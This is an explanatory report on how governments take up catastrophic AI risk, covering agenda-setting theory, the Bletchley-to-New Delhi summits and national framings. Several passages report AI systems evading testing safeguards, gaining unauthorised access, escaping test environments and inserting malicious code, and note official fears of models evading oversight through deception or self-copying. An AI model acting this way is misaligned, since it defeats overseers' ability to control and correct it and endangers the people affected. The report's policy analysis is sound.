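# How governments take up catastrophic AI risk, and the coalitions that drive it

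## What it means for a government to take up catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse, accident or the AI's own actions. Existential risk is the narrower chance that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins humanity's future. For decades, the subject concerned only a small circle of researchers, writers and donors. Governments have since begun to address it, some only in speeches and others through agencies and laws. Political scientists have learned a fair amount about why officials act on some dangers and not others.

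Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a terrorist group getting an AI model to help design a pathogen, or one state using AI to shut down another's power grid. An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, an air force might hand part of its early-warning system to software and go to war over a false alarm. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People who fear it are mostly thinking of misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers never intended. They expect the danger to come above all from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most intellectual work, and from superintelligence, which far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it.

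Specialists have not always divided these risks in the same way. *Concrete actionable policies relevant to AI safety*, a paper that circulated among people worried about AI, distinguishes only between misuse by bad actors and a superintelligence that nobody can control. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, list military instability from new kinds of weapons alongside misaligned AI. The categories also overlap, since an accident could lead to loss of control, and a careless or malicious person could cause the accident. The distinctions matter in politics because governments already have offices for some of these dangers. Police and intelligence services deal with people who mean harm, and safety regulators deal with machinery that fails, but no ministry was created to deal with machines that nobody can switch off.

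### From specialists to politics

One of the earliest guesses about how the worry would reach politics came from Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains. *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) suggested that the question of which species should dominate the planet might take over global politics in the twenty-first century, and called for a world conference on it. By August 1997 the idea had reached the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology, where *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarised an interview de Garis had given to *Wired*. De Garis's 2005 book *The Artilect War*, and a later summary of it, described three sides: "Cosmists" who want to build godlike machines, "Terrans" who want to stop them, and "Cyborgs" who want to become such machines themselves. He wrote that political parties would form along these lines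 and that defence ministries would side with the Cosmists, because neither the United States nor China could let the other get ahead in intelligent weapons. These guesses are specific enough to check. He also predicted a war that would kill billions, but this deserves little weight because his evidence was a line drawn through the death tolls of major wars since Napoleon. The votes he took at his talks, which split between 40/60 and 60/40, are also weak evidence, since people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are a poor sample of any electorate.

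Meanwhile, other specialists were writing proposals. Perry and Uuk's survey of them begins with Bill Joy's call in 2000 for a complete moratorium on AGI research. It also covers the regulatory regimes that Hibbard proposed in 2002 and Hughes in 2007, McGinnis's argument in 2010 that the United States should speed up work on friendly AGI, Wilson's proposal of a treaty in 2013, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for international control in 2014. Perry and Uuk found almost no work on how such a proposal would get through a government. In September 2021, about two years after their survey, British ministers put a sentence about AGI into the UK Government's *National AI Strategy*. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and millions of people tried a capable AI system for themselves, specialists had been writing proposals for two decades, but the worry about catastrophic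 AI risk still had very little official standing.

### Five levels of uptake

Uptake is how far a government treats a risk as its own responsibility. The scale below was made for this report and is not an established measure in political science. It runs roughly from steps that require little of a government to steps that require a lot.

1. Remarks by single politicians. A minister or legislator speaks of the danger in an interview or a debate. No colleague has to agree.
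2. An official government statement. A strategy, white paper or communiqué goes out in the government's name, as the declaration from the Bletchley summit did in November 2023.
3. A standing body or budget. Officials draw salaries to work on the danger and keep doing so after the minister who hired them has gone.
4. A binding rule. A law or regulation obliges somebody, usually a company, to do something about the danger or face a penalty.
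5. Action that costs the government something else it wants, such as growth, military advantage, an ally's goodwill or the support of a rich industry.

Governments can skip levels. A cabinet could hold back a weapon because of the risk without passing a statute or saying anything publicly. A government can also be at different levels for different dangers, with a firm rule against misuse and nothing on loss of control. Whether an act counts as taking up catastrophic AI risk also depends on the reason for it. Limits on chip exports cost the exporting country sales, but they don't count if officials impose them to slow a rival.

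Public concern and media coverage are both distinct from government uptake. People may tell a pollster that AI worries them and then vote on the price of food, because worry differs from salience, the weight people give an issue relative to others. American crime policy shows that public concern, media coverage and government attention can rise together and then diverge. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) tracked press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and hearings in Congress. All three rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After 1968 the three measures diverged, so newspapers alone would have given a misleading picture of the government's attention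 to crime in later years.

Uptake also differs from agreement with the researchers, because only what a government does about the catastrophic risk counts. An official may think the researchers are right and still do nothing, for lack of powers or time. Another may restrict AI for reasons the researchers consider silly.

### How issues reach an agenda

An agenda is the short list of issues that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. Most research on how issues get onto the agenda builds on a few American works, none written with AI in mind.

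According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, John Kingdon wrote *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) to explain policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. He described three largely separate streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want government to fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and redraft solutions, often long before anybody asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. Occasionally a short window opens in which "policy entrepreneurs", people who have put their time and reputation into a proposal, can join all three. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that most windows close unused, and that attention often shifts to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch, so somebody must have a solution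 ready beforehand.

The problem stream is the hard part of Kingdon's scheme for a danger that has not yet happened. Perry and Uuk, who applied the scheme to AI risk, note that a condition becomes a policy problem when the public finds it intolerable, government can do something about it, and people accept that government should. Because nobody has yet experienced the catastrophe, advocates need present-day indicators of the risk, and Perry and Uuk suggest the rate of technical progress or the spread of autonomous weapons. Otherwise, advocates have to wait until a related problem, such as a wave of cyberattacks, gives them an opening for their proposal. But the frame (the way of describing a problem that implies what kind of problem it is and who should handle it) shapes the remedy. Perry and Uuk give the example of travel for disabled people: a legislature buys special vans if it sees a transport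 problem, but rebuilds the buses and subways if it sees a civil rights problem. Officials who take up AI risk as a cybersecurity problem will probably write cybersecurity rules, which may do little about loss of control. Kingdon's scheme therefore suggests long periods of inaction and sudden openings that benefit whoever already has a proposal drafted.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in the early 1990s to explain why policy in a field barely moves for years and then changes suddenly. They start from the idea that governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once. Presidents and legislatures handle major public disputes more or less one at a time and leave everything else to small communities of specialists, agencies and interest groups. When one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and colleagues call it a "policy monopoly". A monopoly depends on a shared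 image of the subject. Civilian nuclear power had one while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise, and the monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. As a monopoly collapses, many newcomers enter the field, most of them wanting change, and for a while small events have large effects. The institutions these newcomers create remain after they leave.

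This account is more hopeful for people who want action before a disaster, since a jump does not require one. A change in how people see the issue may be enough, and minor events can add up to produce that change. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that officials who see the technology as a source of growth will make small adjustments for years, and that policy will then shift abruptly if enough outsiders come to see it as a hazard. Because American government has many points of entry, advocates who fail in Washington may succeed in a state capital. But Baumgartner and colleagues warn that reaching the agenda does not guarantee major change, because opponents often weaken a reform when it comes up for decision. Nor can anyone use the theory to predict the year of a jump, which makes it hard to disprove while policy is changing slowly.

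The economist Anthony Downs was gloomier about the public. His *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) described a cycle of attention, and *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists its five stages: the pre-problem state, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a growing sense of what real progress would cost, gradual decline of interest, and the post-problem state. In the political scientist Matthew Cahn's summary, experts and advocates see the problem early, a crisis alerts the mass public, and support softens once people realise what a solution would cost them. The issue ends in "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

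Downs's cycle fits a future danger poorly at the start. In its pre-problem stage, as Simonpoli (2023) retells it, a highly undesirable condition already exists but most people have not noticed it. A catastrophe that lies ahead has no victims for journalists to find. If the cycle applies at all, the early stage could last for decades, with experts talking mainly to one another. The alarm that followed could be brief, because the costs of holding back a profitable technology are plain from the first day, while nothing in ordinary life keeps reminding people of the harm. Even a short alarm can leave institutions behind. Peters and Hogwood found that organisational activity in government peaks at the height of public concern or just afterwards, so new AI bodies should appear in clusters around scares. Downs thought that institutions founded in the period of enthusiasm tend to remain. Whether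 the new bodies still have money and authority five years later is a better test of uptake than the number that ministers announce.

### Why governments neglect such dangers

These accounts concern attention in general. A harm that is improbable, global and in the future faces further obstacles. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) collected many of these from the literature before consulting practitioners.

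Low probability makes the risk harder for governments to take up, because people tend to judge a risk by counting past cases. For human extinction the count is zero, and would be zero however large the danger was, since nobody would be left to record a case. Because the risk is global, a country that restrains its own companies bears all the losses from doing so but shares the safety with everyone, including rivals that went ahead. Within a country, a company that does dangerous research bears only a little of the possible damage, and economists call the damage to others an externality. Ministers and legislators face elections long before most of the benefits of caution would show. The benefits may never show, because a prevented catastrophe looks much like one that was never going to happen. Voters may not press politicians to act either. Nathan and Hyams cite one study whose respondents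 did not expect an existential risk to come about in the next 500 years, and another which suggests that people do not see the end of humankind as uniquely bad compared with lesser catastrophes.

Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who had roles in the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from civil society and business. The interviewees were widely sceptical that existing arrangements would cope. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Someone who had written AI policy was unsure what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be. Several thought that governance in this area was reactive and that better systems would come only after a sizeable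 disaster.

Sixteen people found through trusted contacts, and then through contacts of those contacts, cannot represent officials in general. Their accounts are still useful evidence of how government looks from inside. They knew about the danger, so the obstacle they describe is something other than ignorance. Nathan and Hyams also cite earlier work on climate policy, in which Rickards and colleagues found that even senior decision-makers with the best intentions struggle to bring about much change while keeping their positions.

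Governments tend to neglect unlikely future dangers, but they often make exceptions. They spend heavily on preparing for wars that may never come, so low probability cannot fully explain the neglect. War has ministries, suppliers and a long history of securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Attention to a future danger without these depends on an advocacy coalition (people from different institutions who share core beliefs and work together over years) or a focusing event (a sudden, visible shock that draws public and official attention at the same time). Relying on shocks is tolerable where the early disasters are small, as when engineers learn from a single plane crash. It is a bad plan for loss of control of AI, because a disaster large enough to convince everybody might also leave people unable to respond.

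### A hard case: one British sentence in 2021

The UK Government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021. In a section near the end on risk, safety and long-term development, ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring to the UK and the world. "Non-aligned" here means misaligned. They then turned to dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure, and distinguished bad actors' use of AI from risks inherent in "unsafe future versions of the technology itself". This language was strikingly close to that of specialists for a government paper of that year.

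It clearly reaches the level of an official statement. The command paper went before Parliament in the government's name, and from then on an official who wanted to raise AGI in a meeting could point to government policy. Oddly, it does so with little support from the level below. Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, the two secretaries of state who signed the foreword, wrote about growth, research excellence and a "pro-innovation" regulatory environment and did not mention the danger.

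It is less clear whether the passage also amounts to a standing body or budget. The UK Government gave the existing Office for AI the job of coordinating work across departments to assess long-term AI safety. Within six months, the government promised to set up "horizon scanning functions" to raise officials' awareness of AI safety. Over a year or more, it would work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers to learn which public actions could "mitigate catastrophic risks". Central government would also consider AI, both narrow and more general, "as a top-level security issue". These commitments could be read as the beginnings of a standing function. But the government attached no sum of money to the passage and named no new staff, although the same document mentions £1 million for research on data trusts. Until the scanning functions existed, the promise to set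 them up counted only as an official statement.

The passage contains no new binding rule. Ministers referred to their powers under the National Security and Investment Act, which they meant to use against "a small number of potentially concerning actors", so here too the law already existed and its target was misuse. A white paper on regulation was to follow in early 2022, and one of the options ministers listed for it was to remove existing burdens on business. The strategy did not make them choose between addressing the AGI risk and pursuing their other aims. They wanted Britain to lead the world in AI and to have the world's most pro-innovation rules, and they could include the sentence about AGI without giving up either aim. The passage is best classed as an official statement with an offer of a standing function.

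### Do the levels reward symbolic acts?

A sceptic may object that this scale gives governments credit for symbolic acts. A statement takes an afternoon to draft, a new institute can be a way to put off a problem, and a law may require companies to do what they were already doing. The usual definitions in policy research do not help much. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a review by the Washington think tank Brookings, counts adoption as successful when an idea beats its competitors and becomes formal public policy, so even an ineffective AI law would qualify.

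The objection is right about the lower levels, which is why action that requires the government to give up something else it wants is a separate level. A cabinet that only wants to look concerned has no motive to make that sacrifice. If a government delays a military system or offends a company whose investment it has been courting, and gives catastrophic risk as the reason, the most likely explanation is that it believes in the risk, or that people it cannot ignore do. The evidence to look for is that part of the government was overruled, such as a finance ministry that wanted the investment or generals who wanted the system.

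Even this test has problems. Motives are usually mixed, and ministers may claim to have acted for safety when they acted for industrial or military advantage. It can be hard to see from outside what a government has given up, particularly in defence. The scale also measures how much a government is willing to sacrifice, not how good its policy is. A country that gave up a great deal for a mistaken policy could score higher than one that passed an effective law with little sacrifice, even though the second country might well be safer.

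## How governments have described the danger

Between 2023 and 2026, governments signed many texts about advanced AI. Some describe the danger as a threat to everyone alive. Others treat it as a matter for the security services, a concern that can wait until America has beaten China, or an issue secondary to economic growth. How a government describes the danger is weak evidence of how much it will do, but a fair guide to what kind of policy will follow.

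### Four frames

The frame closest to the specialists' own treats AI as a safety problem for all humanity. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement on the most capable models, clearly takes this view. Leaders and foreign ministers from about twenty countries signed it in September 2026, together with Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and mentioned recent systems that had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. On this view, no country can manage the danger alone, so common rules are needed. The signatories wanted companies to test models before release and give outside evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new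 institution that could verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses an agreed capability threshold. The major countries that did not sign were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

A government that sees AI as a national security problem asks who might use it against the state. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and announced a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. They said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This broke a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation, as Kraus pointed out in *Liberal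 Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025). The security frame suits misuse, which involves an adversary, better than it suits loss of control over AI. It leads to confidential testing of whether models can help with weapons, vetting of customers and protection against theft, all of which one country can start on its own.

Since January 2025 the United States government has mostly described AI as a race to be won. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Asked about human extinction on 10 September 2026, President Trump told reporters he had no such concerns and was worried instead about the "very bad position" America would be in if it did not win (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The policies that follow from this view are fewer rules, faster permits for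 data centres and more electricity. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had gone further, recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that outperforms the sharpest human minds at every task. Evidence of danger does little to change this view, because someone who thinks superintelligence would be a terrible weapon may conclude that their own side should build it first.

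The remaining frame presents AI as an economic opportunity with side effects. The leaders of the G7, the club of seven rich democracies, used it in their Statement on AI for Prosperity in June 2025. Kraus searched the text for the word "safety" and did not find it. The leaders worried about power grids and about "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution", but left out AI-powered biological threats and deepfake fraud. As remedies, they proposed a road map to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI and plans to meet AI's demand for energy.

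Governments rarely frame AI in only one way. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of von der Leyen's annual speech, lists a plan to help companies "pace the frontier", meaning to hold back the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up. The next items include new programmes for industrial AI in health, transport, farming and defence, so the page could be read as being about either safety or growth. The frames matter most when they conflict. A government focused on protecting humanity would see mandatory testing before release as an obvious step, while one focused on winning a race would see it as a handicap.

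### Why Britain changed course in 2023

In March 2023 British ministers published a white paper that promised a light, "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI. In November they hosted a summit on whether people might lose control of AI.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concludes that the UK shifted its approach because of a perceived crisis and a framing of AI as a threat to the public interest of humanity as a whole. The public release of generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 had set off widespread talk of "existential threats". Cheung uses a type of policy analysis that treats ideas, as well as interests, as causes. Cheung adds that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a source of power in its own right.

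Within months of ChatGPT's release, the British government provided £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. This moved the government up the scale of uptake, from one sentence about AGI in 2021 to a standing body with a budget. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having prompted the move. But the 2021 sentence shows that the idea was already present in government, so the release seems to have raised its priority rather than introduced it.

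But it is hard, in a study of one country, to separate a sense of crisis from other motives that would have led to the same policy. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued at the time in *Jumping on the Bletchley Declaration's Existential AI Risk Bandwagon Hurts the US* that the summit gave the UK, a medium-sized economy, a chance to carve out a role on the world stage. France doesn't fit the crisis explanation well either. Its government saw the same chatbots and heard the same warnings. It had once proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Kraus connects the reversal with Mistral, a French AI company founded that year. If the same shock pushed the British and French governments in opposite directions, what each stood to gain must have mattered too.

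### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced the strongest official language up to then. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models had potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration covered loss of control as well as misuse. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes its line about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

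Some ministers went further than the text. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, compared the moment to the discovery of the ozone hole and spoke of an "existential problem". Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that AI "could endanger the very existence of humanity". In the same speech, she asked whether it was not also existential for an elderly person to lose their health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Castro treated the speech as an American endorsement of doomsday thinking, but that reading fits only the first remark.

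Castro also predicted that calling AI an existential threat would end support for it, since no policymaker would fund a technology that might cause a catastrophe. But Kraus notes that investment announcements at the Paris summit fifteen months later ran to twelve figures. Castro's other complaint has held up better: most of the countries that signed at Bletchley had no frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) and would bear little of the cost of any rules.

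In May 2024, a slightly smaller group of governments met in Seoul and described the danger more precisely. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that listed safety alongside innovation and inclusivity as goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on "severe risks", including models that might "evade human oversight" through deception or by copying themselves without permission. China took part but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments at the same meeting.

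The summit series changed its name and subject in February 2025, when France hosted the AI Action Summit. About sixty countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They commended the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", a much lesser danger than catastrophe. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. J. D. Vance, the American vice president, told the summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety" (quoted by Whittlestone in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*). Britain's reasons are less clear. A government spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security, so by the government's own account, Britain refused partly because the statement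 was too weak.

The next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries endorsed its declaration, and this time the United States signed along with China. The signatories asked for secure, trustworthy and robust AI, and focused mostly on access, skills and growth. They named no danger on the scale that the Bletchley signatories had described.

Over these four meetings the list of signatories grew as the language about danger softened. This may not mean that governments became less concerned, because each host chose the theme and the guests, and India and France had wanted to discuss development and investment from the start. Governments may also have less reason to stay away from a text that names no particular danger. The September 2026 call is consistent with that explanation, since it dealt specifically with control, testing and verification,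 and most of the large AI powers did not join it.

### Did democracies retreat after 2024?

Kraus argued in August 2025, with a good deal of evidence, that liberal democracies were retreating from AI safety. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct that covered tests for "self-replicating" models, but two years later its leaders wrote about prosperity. The British institute dropped "Safety" from its name in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later, with a new duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the AI Act.

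Kraus blames the Trump administration above all, then rivalry with China, pressure from industry and the growing commercial success of AI. The same article cites France's reversal in 2023 as proof that Trump cannot be the whole explanation. That reversal also undermines the article's timing. France, Germany and Italy were resisting rules on general-purpose models at about the time they signed the Bletchley Declaration, so part of the retreat began before the supposed high point. The disappearance of the word "safety" is not strong evidence by itself either, because a government can stop using the word while its officials carry on with the same tests. In July 2025 the renamed British institute announced a £15 million fund for research on how to prevent misaligned AI, a problem closely tied to the fear of losing control.

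European law is a larger exception. The AI Act of 2024 has a category of "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models to public health, safety, security or society as a whole. In July 2025, a month before Kraus wrote, the Commission received a code of practice that experts had drafted to help companies comply. Under the code, developers should assess four dangers in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The phrase "loss of control" had disappeared from the summits but was now in technical guidance for companies, where fewer people would notice it. In October 2026, EU officials still insisted that the act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans.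 Will they?* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report* also continued after the mood changed. The Bletchley governments commissioned it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated experts to advise on it. Both full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, cover loss of control and experts' disagreement about how likely it is. The report is weaker evidence against a retreat than the European law, because governments can sponsor a scientific review without accepting its findings. Kraus counted the report among the exceptions.

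In September 2026, top EU officials again spoke of AI as a danger. On 11 September, Sabah's *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had called for global rules against the risks of AI. Five days later, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that company chiefs were saying "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning AI that improves itself. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) called her language unusually stark. Her speech followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code.

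Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) predicted that AI would dominate the UN's annual week of leaders' meetings. The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, told the General Assembly that the UN should have a "central role" in setting standards, The Brussels Times reported in *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). The Assembly's own language was much milder in 2024, when its resolution described safe systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", a description that does not mention extinction risk.

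*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, and that Trump dismissed the existential risk as a "hoax". Some Europeans were also sceptical of their own leaders. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was deregulating with the tech industry. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the speech's directness, but said it lacked "clear red lines" and an answer to what Europe would do about a system that nobody could show to be under human control.

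Some of the governments that had held back in September signed a second Paris text, which is unconnected with the statement of February 2025. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed on 9 November, including Britain, France and Japan, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China and India did not sign this one either. The signatories want a common way of evaluating frontier models for risks that include cyberattacks, weapons and "model misalignment, including loss of control". Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. The opening paragraph still calls AI an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress.

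Kraus was right about the American government and the summits, and other democracies did follow for roughly a year and a half, but the claim doesn't hold for democracies in general. European officials kept including loss of control in technical guidance, and leaders returned to the subject once they had incidents to cite. Whittlestone, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said that interest rises and falls, and suggested that an AI-related incident might revive it. That account fits 2026 better than a one-way retreat does. In September, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the UK would use its coming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement on AI, which few people would have predicted from the renaming of an institute nineteen months earlier.

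### China's own documents

Chinese officials use the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. British ministers gave much thought to which of the two terms to use, but Chinese officials rarely have to choose, so translators must choose for them.

Wasil and Durgin compared how China and the United States describe extreme AI risks. They searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", using simplified Chinese for the Chinese sources, and collected statements by officials, senior academics and company experts. They found similar fears in both countries. Scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic. In 2024 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards told companies to be cautious with any model able "to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify".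 The same committee wanted services to suspend users who repeatedly tried to generate "illegal, unhealthy information", and its list of main risks included content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

Wasil and Durgin searched only for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their work could not show how common such views were in either country. They say it was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Many of the most vivid Chinese quotations also come from professors. Still, the work establishes that officials in Beijing were using the language of extreme risk by 2024 and putting some of it into standards.

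Later documents go further. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, said that AI might one day replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and gave more space to the chance that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The committee is a technical body that writes for companies and regulators, and China's diplomats write differently. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the government released in Shanghai in July 2025, has thirteen points, most of them about infrastructure, adoption, open cooperation and help for poorer countries. One point covers safety, including risk testing, tiered management and sharing information about threats. China's domestic documents thus combine warnings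 about danger to humanity with political control, while its diplomacy mainly promotes the opportunities of AI.

Wasil and Durgin's 2024 comparison of American and Chinese views is out of date on the American side. They quoted a bipartisan group of senators who wanted Congress to work out how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be. Some legislators still talk like this, but the president now says he has no concerns about extinction. Wasil and Durgin also noted that China had no AI safety institute. In February 2025, a group of Chinese research bodies launched an association to fill that role in international meetings.

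Using similar language about AI has not led governments to sign the same statements. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. When the Finnish and Norwegian leaders called for something very similar in September 2026, China was not among the signatories.

### African governments

For most African governments, AI is a product sold by foreign companies, and they describe it mainly as an opportunity. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026. It also examines national strategies from twelve countries, according to its introduction, though its method section lists thirteen. It rates each document on its tone and on its emphasis on development and on safety.

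Every strategy scored high on development. Only Nigeria and Morocco scored high on safety, and six countries scored low: Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania. The risks that governments described were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to what they call structural safety, which includes misaligned AI, the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy. A country's public statements could differ a good deal from its strategy. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium to high on safety, but its statements rated low, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

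Iluobe and Selvan partly accept that safety is a luxury for governments short of hospitals and electricity, but they point out that disinformation and surveillance are already doing harm in Africa. They think familiarity also matters, because a deepfake of a politician has a victim and fits existing law, unlike a danger from future systems. Their ratings depend on two readers' judgement of a small and mixed collection, and they left out some material because of its language. Even so, their finding that development comes first is hard to doubt, since it held in every strategy.

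The finding about neglect may already need revision. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the September 2026 call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris declaration in November. Iluobe and Selvan had rated Kenya and South Africa among the governments more attentive to governance. The call also included a promise to act "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" and an offer to give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, so a government could sign it in support of both safety and development.

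### What parliaments discuss

Parliamentary debates show what a much larger number of politicians choose to raise than summit declarations, which come from small groups of leaders and diplomats. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 of them, and a language model then identified 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. On a test set of 538 speeches, the model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was relevant.

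Within those 5,317 speeches, job displacement and loss of income made up 53.1% of the content about threats. Control over workers came next with 19.5%, followed by fear of falling behind in the AI economy and skills gaps. Politicians mostly wanted to promote AI. Enabling and investing in it accounted for 55.2% of the responses they proposed, and regulating and restricting it for 21.8%. Parties in government emphasised opportunity more than parties in opposition did. The radical left was the clearest exception, since about nine in ten of its speeches with a clear view of AI described it as a threat to work.

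This is good evidence that the opportunity frame reaches well beyond ministries of finance. It doesn't show how rarely members of parliament raise catastrophic risk, because Chueri and Törnberg studied only speeches about AI and work. They would have excluded a speech warning that AI could kill millions if it did not mention jobs. Any such speeches are among the roughly 14,000 that their search found but they set aside, along with an unknown number of false hits. The collection also ends in April 2026, so it misses anything politicians said about the agents that escaped that summer.

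## Defence and security establishments

Defence ministries and security agencies seem well suited to take up catastrophic AI risk because they already spend heavily on preparing for disasters that may never happen. But they are used to thinking of a disaster as something an enemy does, which fits the misuse of AI better than the loss of control over it.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

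In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the Copenhagen School argued that people turn an issue into a security issue by how they talk about it. A speaker with authority tells an audience, such as a legislature, that something valuable, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. The speaker then asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience accepts, the speaker has securitised the issue. Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a rival's AI will soon locate every one of the country's nuclear submarines, and asks for a secret budget and the power to commandeer data centres. Under the theory, the minister has securitised the issue if parliament agrees, whether or not the claim about the submarines is true.

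*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of securitisation from normal politics, in which officials trade an issue off against other things people want. In threat-based securitisation, officials point to an adversary and justify exceptional measures in the name of survival. Risk-based securitisation falls between this and ordinary risk management. Officials still treat the issue as special, but they describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions and safety margins. Ordinary risk management needs neither an enemy nor an emergency. Aviation regulators, for example, make manufacturers test parts and report faults for decades without claiming that the nation's survival is at stake. The paper also distinguishes national securitisation, which aims to protect the state, from "macrosecuritisation", which aims to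 protect humanity.

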